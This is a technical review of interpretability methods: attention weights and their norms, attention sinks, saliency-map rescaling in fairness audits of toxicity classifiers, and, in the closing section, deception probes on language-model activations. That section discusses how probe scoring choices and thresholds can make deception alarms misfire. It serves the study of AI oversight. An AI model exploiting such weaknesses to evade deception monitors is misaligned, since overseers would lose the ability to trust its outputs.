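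Cunningham and Muça Cirone intervened more broadly and got a different result. When they shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's perplexity rose steadily. They attribute this to the direction of the sink's vector, which had a cosine of about −0.2 with the vectors of other tokens, while those vectors had cosines of about +0.2 with one another. When a head spreads small weights over many tokens, their contributions accumulate in a shared direction, and the sink subtracts from the total. The two experiments need not conflict, because heads where the sink already takes nearly all the weight have little left to subtract from.

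A sink's weight is a fair measure of how much the head scales down its other contributions, though a poor measure of how much information the sink supplies. Because weights sum to 1, a sink with a weight of 0.7 leaves 0.3 for everything else. If the sink were removed and the remaining weights rescaled to sum to 1, every other contribution in that head would be about 3.3 times as large. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that sinks carry structured information about the whole input that shapes the output.

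### Audits that read the weights

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) studied gender bias in models that predict people's occupations from short biographies. According to *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), the study used the attention on words such as "he" and "she" to verify the bias, on the grounds that "the attention weights indicate which tokens are most predictive".

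That reasoning also depends on the lengths of the vectors. Pronouns are among the most common words in English, and common words have short vectors in BERT, so the attention weights in a similar model could overstate how much it relies on pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers may not share this pattern, and a possible overstatement isn't evidence that they ignored gender. The audit's conclusion may well be right, but the attention weights are weak support for it.

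Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, read toxicity classifiers in the same way. They list the token with the highest attention in two Wikipedia comments, one for a BERT classifier and one for a RoBERTa classifier. In the ordinary models, these tokens were the names "Dan" and "Emilia". After their fairness adjustment, the top tokens were "Wikipedia" and "article", which they describe as more relevant to the task. They did not account for the lengths of the vectors.

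Accounting for vector length might strengthen the finding here. If the fine-tuned classifiers kept BERT's tendency to give rarer words longer vectors, a name such as "Emilia" would contribute more than its attention weight indicates. Nobody has reported the calculation, so a possible error in either direction remains untested.

The study's main claim does not depend on those two examples. Zayed and colleagues measured fairness by swapping the gendered words in template sentences and comparing how often the classifier called the text toxic. Their score is 1 minus the difference between the two rates, so a model that calls both versions toxic equally often scores 1. This tests behaviour directly, so measuring vector lengths could not overturn the result. They acknowledge that the test covers only simple templates and two genders, and that it compares averages, so it could miss differences in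 how the predictions are distributed.

Their adjustment also provides evidence against a simple reading of attention maps, since a model that attends to more of the sentence is evidently not always less biased. The adjustment multiplies the dot products of queries and keys by a constant before the softmax, which spreads the attention weights out or concentrates them. Spreading them gave the best fairness for BERT on all three datasets, but for RoBERTa, concentrating them worked best on two of the three.

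Auditors of language models still use raw attention weights. *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts* (2025) compares the last-layer attention weights that Vicuna and Mistral, two open models, produce for neutral and subtly biased prompts. It gives the full formula for a head's output, including the value vectors, but analyses only the weights. Correcting this would not be difficult, because *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) works out the decomposition for current models, which use RMSNorm and let several query heads share one set of keys and values.

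### A comparison on hallucinations

*Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) compares raw weights with norm-weighted attention directly, on a task closer to safety than separators or word alignment. The task was to find the tokens in a generated text that its source document does not support. Ogasa and Arase ran each text through Llama 3 8B and computed three features for every token in every head: how much attention the token received on average, how evenly that attention was spread over later tokens, and how evenly the token spread its own. They trained a small classifier on these features twice, once with raw weights and once with norm-weighted attention. The texts were responses from RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 in which annotators had marked the hallucinated passages.

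The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged tokens that were truly hallucinated (precision) with the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flagged (recall):

| Task | Raw weights | Norm-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 56.3 | 55.6 |
| Describing structured data | 55.3 | 55.2 |
| Summarising news | 42.7 | 44.5 |

Restoring the length helped a little with summaries and made almost no difference on other tasks. In question answering, however, precision rose from 47.7% to 57.4% while recall fell from 68.7% to 54.0%, so the norm-weighted detector raised fewer false alarms but missed more hallucinations. An auditor might care about that trade-off more than the F1 score.

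This is evidence that raw weights can be good enough for a trained detector. Ogasa and Arase's classifier received separate figures for every head and learned how much to rely on each, so it could make up for part of what the weights omit. A person reading a heat map has not learned how much to rely on each head. The experiment also tested only detection. Llama 3 processed texts written by other models, so its attention could not explain why those models hallucinated.

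### Low attention to words a model relies on

In an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, attention maps misled people about whether a model relied on gender. Three graduate students read biographies in which the shading of each word reflected its attention weight, along with a model's prediction that the person was a physician or a surgeon. They judged whether gender had influenced 50 predictions from each of two models that relied on gender equally. They attributed 66% of the first model's predictions to gender, but none of the second's. They also found the second model's maps fairly trustworthy, rating them 2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for the first model's.

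Both models reached about 96% accuracy, whereas similar models without access to gendered words reached about 93%. The difference shows that the models used gender, but not how many individual predictions gender decided, so the 66% is not a correct answer to compare the 0% against.

In a different, simpler model, attention weights can mislead because they leave out the lengths of the vectors they multiply. This model applies attention directly to word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent individual words, so no information passes between words beforehand. Pruthi and colleagues found that when such a model gave little attention to gendered words, the embeddings of those words became considerably longer, which offset the low weights. When the researchers set the attention on those words to zero, accuracy at identifying a person's gender fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, which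 showed that the model had been relying on them.

The students saw maps from a recurrent model, which reads the sentence word by word in both directions before it applies attention. By then, the vector at "medicine" can contain information from the "she" two words earlier. This kind of model can therefore identify gender without longer embeddings for the gendered words, and those embeddings did not grow longer. The model still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time when the attention on gendered words was set to zero.

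Norm weighting could therefore expose the reliance on gender in the simple model but would miss it in the recurrent one. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector would raise the score of "medicine" or "practices" if those vectors were long, but the result would not point to gender. So the drop from 66% to 0% is not an example of an error caused by ignoring magnitude.

Even in the simple model, norm weighting might give only a partial warning. One version gave the gendered words 0.8% of the attention and still had 99.2% accuracy. Their vectors would have to be about 124 times as long on average for their weighted lengths to match those of all the other words together. The classifier can work with much shorter vectors because its output depends on the sum along one direction, where words unrelated to gender may add little. A norm-weighted map could therefore rank the gendered words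 higher but still not place them at the top. Pruthi and colleagues plotted the lengths but did not recompute the map or show readers a corrected one, so this case is the closest thing to a reversal in a fairness audit but does not demonstrate one.

The recurrent case is the better guide to present-day systems because transformers also mix information between tokens, and they do so at every layer. The activation at a word's position in the last layer may therefore hold little that is specific to that word. A last-layer attention map, whether or not it accounts for vector lengths, shows which positions the model drew on, but tracing their content back to particular input words requires another method.

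### Long vectors that cancel or go unread

Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that norm weighting ignores how the vectors combine. Suppose a layer adds the weighted vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1). Norm weighting scores them 3, 3 and 1. The first two cancel, so the output is (0, 1), which comes entirely from the vector with the lowest score.

Their alternative, the contribution weight, measures how far each weighted vector extends in the direction of the layer's whole output y:

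c = α × (‖f(x)‖ / ‖y‖) × cos(f(x), y)

Contribution weights sum to 1 over all tokens and heads, and a vector that opposes the output gets a negative weight. In the example, the weights are 0, 0 and 1.

To see how much each factor matters, Cunningham and Muça Cirone took millions of contribution weights from Llama 3.1 8B and calculated how much of their variance each product of factors could explain, on a scale from 0 to 1:

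| Product | All tokens | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight alone | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Weight × length | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight × cosine | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Length × cosine | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

The length matters greatly when the comparison includes the first token, because it corrects for the sink. Among the other tokens, which include the words an auditor would usually ask about, adding the length raises the figure only from 0.449 to 0.579, while adding the cosine raises it to 0.834. Much of the benefit of norm weighting in current models may therefore come from discounting the first token, which few auditors would have mistaken for evidence.

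These figures show how well each product approximates the paper's own measure, but not whether that measure is right. To test this, the paper ran an intervention on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek). At each layer, it ranked the tokens by one of the measures, set the transformed vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded the change in perplexity. If a measure is good, removing the highest-ranked tokens should do the most damage and removing the lowest-ranked should do the least. Raw weights did worst, multiplying by length improved on them, and adding direction brought the largest gain.

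The main version of this test protected sinks from removal. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone lifted the protection, removing the tokens with the largest raw weights made the models collapse at once. They count this against raw attention because it ranked meaningless tokens highest. But removing those tokens destroyed the models' performance, so the tokens were important in at least one sense, and by that standard the raw weights ranked them correctly.

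The three-vector example shows how both can be true. The second vector has a contribution weight of 0, yet without it the output would be (3, 1), more than three times as long and in a very different direction. A contribution weight describes the makeup of the output the model produced, so an auditor who wants to know whether the model would have decided differently without a piece of information needs to measure the effect of removing it.

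Both measures also consider only the layer's output, and later layers may not use all of it. If a token adds a long vector at right angles to the direction that separates "physician" from "surgeon", it has no direct effect on that decision. An auditor can replace the direction of the output with the direction that the audit is about, as Ferrando and colleagues do in their formula for effects on logits. This works for direct effects on the final prediction, but many later components use a middle layer's output, so there is no single direction to choose.

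A more modest defence of norm weighting is that it gives an upper limit, since a term's direct effect along any direction of length 1 cannot exceed α × ‖f(x)‖. A small value therefore rules out a large direct effect, but a large value does not establish one, so norm weighting is better suited to dismissing a suspicion based on raw weights than to confirming it. Dismissing the suspicion can still be a mistake, because many small terms can add up and, as in the recurrent model, the information may have entered through another position.

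Intervention tests avoid these difficulties only if they change every vector that carries the information being tested. Setting the attention on gendered words to zero in the recurrent model left its accuracy above 99%, and an auditor who took that as proof that the model didn't rely on gender would have cleared a biased model. Swapping the words in the input, as Zayed and colleagues did, changes every vector that depends on them, including those at other word positions. It shows that gender affects the result but not by what route, which is usually enough for a fairness audit.

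### The dispute over attention as explanation

These problems are part of a wider debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions at all. Pruthi and colleagues summarise two of the best-known criticisms. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found alternative attention weights that left a trained model's predictions unchanged. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found that they often had to set a great many of the largest weights to zero before the prediction changed.

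Short vectors could account for some of this. If an experimenter moves 0.3 of the weight from one vector of length 0.1 to another of the same length, the output changes by at most 0.06, so very different attention maps can produce nearly the same output. Deleting a large weight on a short vector also changes the output little. If so, the experiments are evidence against explaining the prediction with weights alone, but weights and vectors together might still explain it.

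But magnitude can only partly explain why attention weights can change without affecting the output. When two vectors are nearly identical, moving weight between them barely changes the output, however long they are, and models that mix information between neighbouring words tend to produce such vectors. Pruthi and colleagues also object that the model never produces Jain and Wallace's alternative weights, so an auditor would never encounter them.

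Bricken and Pehlevan suggest rescaling every value vector to length 1 inside the model, so that a large weight can no longer fall on a short value vector. They trained one GPT-2 model with this change and one without it, and the two performed almost identically in training. The weights would still not fully measure contribution, because the output matrix W_O can stretch some vectors more than others and contributions can still cancel each other.

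## Saliency maps rescaled for display

Unlike attention weights, gradient attributions measure how a model's final output responds to each part of the input. Some are in the same units as the output, so their size has a definite meaning until plotting software rescales the map.

### Attributions that add up

Let F(x) be the score that a classifier gives to an input x, and let x_i be one entry of that input, such as the brightness of a pixel. The gradient ∂F/∂x_i is the rate at which the score changes when x_i changes slightly. Multiplying it by the entry gives an attribution called gradient × input:

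x_i × ∂F/∂x_i

If the score is a weighted sum of the input's entries, multiplying each entry by its gradient gives exactly what that entry adds to the score. This can fail in a neural network because its response can level off. Suppose a score equals x between 0 and 1, then stays at 1 as x increases further. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the gradient and the gradient times the input both assign x a value of 0, even though the score would fall from 1 to 0 if x were set to 0.

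Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is exactly how much the score changed. This always works. By the chain rule, F changes along the path at a rate equal to the sum of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i over all entries, and integrating that rate gives the whole change:

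Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

This property, called completeness, also lets the auditor check the arithmetic, because software approximates the integral with an average over a limited number of points. But completeness does not show that the method has divided the total correctly, since crediting the whole change to the first word would also satisfy it.

Each word enters a language model as an embedding, so its gradient is a vector that the analyst has to reduce to one number. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of doing this, including gradient L2 and gradient × input. Gradient L2 is the length of the gradient vector. Gradient × input is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Gradient L2 therefore leaves out the embedding's length and the cosine.

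### Three losses that are easy to confuse

A finished map may have lost the input factor, the signs or the overall scale, and these losses have different consequences. Take the score 4x₁ + x₂ − x₃ and the input (0.1, 3, 2), with a baseline of zero:

| Map | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input (here the same as integrated gradients) | 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 1.4 |
| Gradient only | 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
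| Absolute values | 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 5.4 |
| Divided by the largest value | 0.13 | 1 | −0.67 | 0.47 |

Without the input factor, x₁ ranks first, although it adds little to the score. Bastings and colleagues give an extreme example, using a film review and a BERT sentiment classifier. Gradient L2 ranked the token "eastwood" highest, gradient × input ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients placed it in the middle. Some of that disagreement comes from sign, because gradient L2 is the length of a vector and cannot be negative, while gradient × input can.

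Taking absolute values makes x₃ look like support for the classification when it is evidence against it.

Dividing a saliency map by its largest value multiplies every entry by the same positive number, so the order and signs of the entries stay the same. An auditor can still use the rescaled map to find which word mattered most in a single comment. The rescaling causes errors only when the auditor compares one map with another.

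Suppose a toxicity classifier scores two three-word comments that both begin with the same slur. The words' attributions are 0.02, 0.01 and 0 in the first comment and 2.0, 1.0 and 0 in the second. After rescaling, both maps show 1, 0.5 and 0, even though the slur moves the toxicity score a hundred times more in the second comment. If the score is a logit that would otherwise be 0, adding 0.02 raises the probability of toxicity from 50% to 50.5%, while adding 2.0 raises it to 88%. An auditor with only the rescaled maps would report that the classifier relies on the slur equally in both comments.

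### Maps from randomised networks

A dispute that began in 2018 involved all of these losses. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. This destroys what a network has learned, so its saliency maps ought to change. For several methods, the maps of the trained and randomised networks looked alike and ranked pixels similarly.

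Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, replied in defense of integrated gradients, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. They traced the high rank correlation to Adebayo and colleagues' decisions to take absolute values and to include pixels whose attribution had to be zero. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and with a black baseline the factor x_i − x′_i is zero for those pixels in any network. Taking absolute values removes the negative attributions, so all the black pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half of their positions.

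The correlation between the trained and randomised networks fell to 0 when the signs were kept, and to about 0.4 when absolute values were used but black pixels were excluded. The input factor explains the remaining correlation, because two random vectors multiplied by the same digit image had an average correlation of 0.424.

Scale did not affect these correlations, because dividing a map by a constant does not change any pixel's rank. Sundararajan and Taly described scaling as a separate fault in the pictures, including their own. They had given positive and negative attributions separate colour channels, but had still stretched each map from its minimum to its maximum, which "destroys the magnitude information". So they printed the total attribution under each map. The total fell towards 0 as they randomised the network, because the score for the original digit fell and completeness ties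 the total to that score. The pictures alone did not show this fall.

The total cannot reliably identify a network that has learned nothing. The random weights had a standard deviation of only 0.01, and weights that small tend to produce small scores. A random network with larger weights could have a large total.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) answered in an expanded paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which reports the correlations both with and without absolute values. They confirm that the signed correlation for integrated gradients and gradient × input drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random. They keep the warning about appearances, because the outline of a bird remained visible in these maps after they had randomised several blocks of the network. Multiplying by the input prints the image onto the map even when the gradient is noise, so restoring the input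 factor can mislead anyone who judges maps by eye.

A second experiment in the paper trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. The integrated gradients maps changed, especially in sign, but still showed the digit clearly enough that an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations. Printing the total might not help, since a network that has memorised its labels can give high scores.

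The paper acknowledges in a footnote that rescaling every map to the range from −1 to 1 ignores the fact that integrated gradients add up to the output. It argues that this property "cannot usually be visualized" and will not affect how people perceive the maps. That is a fair defence of an experiment about perception, but an auditor needs the total for a different purpose, and a number under the map is enough to convey it. Rescaling would also hide an error in the paper's derivation for a linear model, which gives integrated gradients as half their true size, so that they would add up to only half of the change in output.

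Restoring the signs overturned the correlation result for integrated gradients. The scale affected only what a viewer could learn from the pictures, so the dispute is not an example of a missing magnitude reversing a result.

Later work also found limits to what the randomisation test can establish. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that the test favours noisy maps, because noise differs from one map to the next whether or not the model has changed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, had failed the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Yet it was better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients at finding the image regions that lowered the model's prediction when blurred. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*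 (2021) found that Guided Backpropagation passes a version of the test built on different tasks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

### Differences between classes

Guided Backpropagation had another bad reputation, which was that it drew the same map whichever class an analyst asked about. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, argue that normalisation was hiding the difference. They fine-tuned an image classifier on photographs that can contain several kinds of object, and made one map for each kind present. When they reduced two maps of the same photograph to zero and non-zero pixels, the maps agreed almost everywhere. They then compared the average values of the maps before any normalisation:

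difference = |average₁ − average₂| / max(average₁, average₂)

The result ranged from 0 to 0.8. At 0.8, one map is on average five times as strong as the other. Stretching each map over the full colour range would remove that difference.

This shows that the maps differ in scale, but Gu and Tresp's remedy does not restore it. They divide each colour channel of a map by its own sum, subtract one class's map from another's, and keep the positive part. The division again removes each map's overall strength, so the new map shows how attribution for the two classes is spread over the image.

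They tested the remedy on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the classifier. Most methods produced nearly the same map before and after the attack. The new maps of one photograph of a vulture highlighted the head when the attack failed, and the wings when it made the classifier label the bird a kite. Disturbing the pixels highlighted by the new maps also restored more of the classifier's accuracy than disturbing those highlighted by the other methods. This intervention test has some relevance to security, but it supports subtracting one class's map from another's and does not show whether the fivefold difference in strength mattered.

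### Choosing what to divide by

The largest value is a poor choice for scaling even a single map. Gu and Tresp describe it as noisy and often an outlier. If one pixel has an attribution of 50 and all the others lie between 1 and 2, dividing by the maximum puts all the others in the bottom 4% of the colour range.

Binder and colleagues add a statistical objection. Most summary statistics settle down as the sample grows, but the maximum of draws from a normal distribution keeps rising. Two maps can therefore receive different scales by chance, which adds noise to any measured distance between them. They divide by the root mean square instead:

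√( (1/n) Σ_i A_i² )

Here A_i is the attribution of pixel i and n is the number of pixels. They measure spread around zero rather than the map's average because zero means that a pixel contributed nothing. They accept the maximum for display, where the aim is a readable picture.

Dividing by a steadier number still removes the total. Dividing each toxicity map by its own root mean square turns both maps into roughly 1.55, 0.77 and 0.

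To preserve the difference, the analyst has to divide every map by the same number. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) do this in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, for networks that detect disease and damage in barley. They observe that maps scaled separately appear equally important even when their magnitudes differ drastically. They therefore use one normalising value for the whole set, and prefer the 99th percentile to the maximum because outliers affect it less. If both toxicity maps are divided by 2.0, one becomes 0.01, 0.005 and 0, which is almost blank, and the other becomes 1, 0.5 and 0.

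Values above the 99th percentile all receive the strongest colour, so the scale cannot distinguish the most extreme attributions from one another, and these may be the ones that matter in an audit. Printing the totals partly compensates for this. The maps must also come from the same method, since different methods produce values of very different sizes.

A common scale can itself mislead when the attribution is a plain gradient. Many classifiers turn a logit f into a probability p with the sigmoid function, and the two gradients are related by:

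∂p/∂x_i = p(1 − p) × ∂f/∂x_i

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the classifier outputs a probability of 0.5 and about 0.001 when it outputs 0.999, so the same logit gradient gives a probability gradient about 250 times smaller in the second case. If all the maps share one scale, the comments that the classifier flags with the highest confidence could look as if no word in them mattered. Rescaling each map separately would remove this factor without doing harm, and so would using logits. Integrated gradients are less affected because the path also passes through inputs on which the classifier is less confident.

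### Aggregated maps of toxic comments

Rescaling has more influence when an auditor combines thousands of maps. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) combined maps from a BERT classifier of toxic Wikipedia comments. They computed gradient L2 for every token and turned each comment into a list with one entry per word in the model's vocabulary, keeping only the five highest scores. They then scaled each list to length 1 because they considered raw scores not directly comparable across comments. The ten words with the highest averages over the toxic training comments were mostly swear words and insults such as "idiot".

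An intervention test followed. Ebert and colleagues inserted each word at a random place in 10,000 non-toxic comments, and separately masked it wherever it occurred in 8,858 toxic ones. They compared their list with words that are statistically associated with the toxic label and with 13 identity terms, such as "gay", "muslim" and "atheist". The table gives the average change in the probability of toxicity, in percentage points:

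| Word list | Inserted into non-toxic comments | Masked in toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average salience | +41 | −34 |
| Statistical association with the toxic label | +31 | −22 |
| Identity terms | +6 | −12 |

The classifier relies heavily on the salient words, regardless of context. Identity terms had a low average effect of 6 points, but the standard deviation was 8 points, so the effect could be much larger in individual cases. In one example from the paper, the classifier assigned an 85% probability of toxicity to "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people".

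Scaling each list to length 1 gives every comment equal weight, which can change how the words rank. Suppose "idiot" is the only salient word in two comments, with a score of 0.02 in each, and "atheist" is the only one in a third, with a score of 2.0. "Idiot" averages 0.67 and "atheist" 0.33 with scaling, compared with about 0.013 and 0.67 without it. The scaled average reflects how often a word dominates a comment. The unscaled average is sensitive to rare but strong effects, so an auditor looking for discrimination against a small group might need it.

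Ebert and colleagues did not compare the two, so nobody knows whether the unscaled list would have contained an identity term. The insertion test supports their positive finding because it measured the classifier's output directly. But it could not detect omitted terms, because it covered only words already on one of the three lists.

They chose gradient L2 because Bastings and colleagues had found it the most faithful method for this kind of task in BERT. That study planted artificial tokens that determined the label, including in toxicity data, and checked whether each method ranked them at the top. Ebert and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they looked for a group of film reviews that give away the verdict with a rating such as "3 out of 10". In the group that gradient L2 produced, 98% of the reviews contained such a rating, compared with 13% for integrated gradients. Completeness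 evidently doesn't guarantee better results in finding the words a model depends on, and a method that omits both the input factor and the sign can do well.

### Raw scores in a fairness audit

In a more recent study of hate-speech detection, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared scalings in passing. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and three language models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each comment, they took the attribution of the race, gender or religion term, or the largest one in absolute value if there were several. They then replaced the term with those of other groups and measured how much the predicted probability changed. If an explanation method can detect bias, comments with high attributions on identity terms should also show large changes.

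Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that they tried normalising the attributions but got the best results with raw scores. We would expect this if magnitude carries information, since rescaling each map to its own maximum would give an identity term a score of 1 whenever it ranked first, however little it changed the prediction. But they give no figures and do not specify the normalisation, so the footnote is weak evidence and cannot count as a documented reversal.

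Wang and colleagues' main results show how useful raw scores can be within one model. They used gradient L2 to rank 4,000 Qwen3-4B predictions on comments that mention race. Changing the group moved the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the top half, compared with 0.09 in the bottom half. Methods that average the signed entries of a word's gradient did considerably worse than those that take its length, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of getting the direction of each word's contribution right. Sundararajan and Taly needed the sign to tell a trained network from a random one, but including it made results worse here, where the auditor only wanted to know whether the identity term mattered.

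Raw attribution scores did not work for comparing bias across models. Wang and colleagues tried to pick the fairest of several versions of a model, some of which they had adjusted to reduce bias, by averaging each version's attributions on identity terms. No attribution method consistently matched simply swapping the terms in a validation set and measuring how the model's output changed. The researchers suggest that the adjustments affect the attributions as well as the behaviour. A common colour scale would not make the scores comparable, because the same value may represent different amounts of bias from one model to another.

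Developers can also train a model to give small attributions to sensitive words, which may hide bias instead of removing it. Wang and colleagues trained BERT models with a penalty on these attributions. They found that they could still use gradient L2 scores to distinguish more biased predictions from less biased ones within a model, but attention-based scores became much less reliable.

The study excludes models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because attribution methods traced those models' predictions mainly to the reasoning rather than the comment. If an identity term influences the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer, a map of the final step can show a small attribution for the term however the map is scaled.

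## Cosine scores in deception probes

A deception probe turns an activation into one score, and an auditor acts when that score passes a threshold. Some scoring formulas include the activation's norm and others divide it out. No deception study appears to have tested the effect of dropping the norm. Researchers also use cosines to compare the directions of two probes, to judge whether two kinds of deception share a representation. There is good evidence that the ordinary cosine can mislead in these comparisons, but the error comes from leaving out the variance along each direction, not the norm.

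### Three scores for one activation

Deception probes use the cosine and projection scores from earlier, and also a logistic score. If a is an activation and u a vector of length 1 that points from honest activations towards deceptive ones, the cosine score is (a · u) / ‖a‖ and the projection score is a · u. The third score is:

logistic score = σ(w · a + b)

In the logistic probe, w is a learned vector of any length, b is a learned constant called the bias, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the result into a probability. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compares this probe with the simpler mass-mean probe, whose direction is the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one. The mass-mean probe scores an activation by projecting it onto that direction.

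Suppose an activation has norm 10 and cosine 0.3 with u, and the logistic probe has w = u and b = −4. Doubling the activation has these effects:

| Score | Original activation | Doubled activation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Projection | 3 | 6 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Doubling the activation changes the logistic probe's verdict at a threshold of 0.5 because it doubles w · a but not the bias. With a bias of zero, doubling would still raise the probability from 0.95 to 0.998, but it could never move the probability across 0.5.

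### An alarm that depends on the norm

For example, an activation A with norm 10 and cosine 0.3 with the probe direction has a projection of 3, while an activation B with norm 100 and cosine 0.1 has a projection of 10. A cosine threshold of 0.2 flags only A, and a projection threshold of 5 flags only B.

To find out which alarm is right, the auditor can first ask the model the question neutrally, take the answer as its belief, and check whether each flagged response contradicts it. The auditor can also remove the component along u from each activation, rerun the rest of the model and see which response becomes honest. Removing a random component of the same size provides a control. Both responses may be deceptive, or neither may be, and in either case at least one threshold is badly placed.

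The architecture gives a weaker hint in favour of the cosine. In a pre-norm model with equal gains, the next sublayer receives three times as much of u from A as from B, in proportion to their cosines. This does not show that the sublayer uses that component to deceive.

A tenfold difference in norm is unusual within one layer. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured norms at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the standard deviation was between 1.7% and 8.5% of the mean at every layer after the first three. The cosine and the projection rank two activations differently only when the ratio of the norms exceeds the ratio of the cosines. If one norm is 10% larger, the rankings can differ only when the cosines are within 10% of each other.

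Larger gaps do occur. The Gemma model described earlier had a spread of about 53%, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* reports large variation when attention sinks are pooled with ordinary tokens. A probe that scores every token of a prompt could therefore receive pairs like A and B.

Activation norms also differ greatly between models. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports average late-layer norms of 22.7 for a Mistral model, 39.6 for a Llama model and 783.2 for a Qwen model. For an activation of average norm, a projection of 5 means a cosine of 0.22 in the Mistral model and 0.006 in the Qwen model, so an auditor cannot reuse one model's projection threshold on the other.

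### How deception probes scale activations

Many current probes standardise activations, which is different from dividing by the norm. For each coordinate j, the analyst subtracts the average m_j over the dataset and divides by the standard deviation s_j:

a′_j = (a_j − m_j) / s_j

The same m_j and s_j apply to every activation, so an unusually long one can generally still be told apart from a short one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trains logistic probes on activations scaled this way. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) does the same, using the settings of an influential probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. Its mass-mean probe instead uses the raw projection, which has no natural zero point.

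Bajwa and Poesio conclude that thresholds are not comparable between the two probes, so they report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a bias or multiplying every activation by the same factor doesn't change it, but dividing each activation by its own norm can.

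Analysts sometimes remove scale because it would give the probe information it should not use. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) standardises hidden activations separately for each model, so that the audit probe cannot identify a model by the size of its activations. *Rift* (2026) discards each activation's norm and describes the activation by its cosines with the activations of 48 neutral prompts. This puts activations with different numbers of coordinates into a common format. In this format, a deception probe trained on one model family transferred to others.

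The choice of threshold can affect a probe's measured performance even when the scaling stays the same. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports reproducing Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' results only by following their released code rather than their written method. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores for individual tokens. The written method averaged the scores within each response, then chose a threshold that would wrongly flag 1% of responses. Token scores usually vary more than response averages, so the code's threshold would tend to be higher.

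### Scoring with and without the norm

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, include a cosine probe in a comparison with linear, attention-based and SAE probes. They presented the work at a 2025 workshop and posted it in October 2026. Their honesty test used Llama 3.3 70B and MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. The cosine probe compares an activation with the average dishonest activation c₊ and the average honest one c₋:

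score = cos(a, c₊) − cos(a, c₋)

The experiment tested how few dishonest examples a probe needs. With one to ten dishonest examples, adding a large set of honest ones raised AUROC by an average of 0.055 for the five best probes, compared with training on equal numbers of honest and dishonest examples. This is useful for an auditor who has caught a model lying only a few times, but it does not measure the effect of the activation norm. The cosine and linear probes differ both in how they find a direction and in how they scale activations, so either difference could explain a gap in their performance.

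The cosine probe scores an activation a as a/‖a‖ · (c₊/‖c₊‖ − c₋/‖c₋‖). Replacing a/‖a‖ with a would give a clean test of the activation norm's effect, because nothing else in the score would change. The cosine probe still depends partly on magnitude when it averages a response's activations before taking the cosine, because a token with norm 100 contributes ten times as much to the average as one with norm 10.

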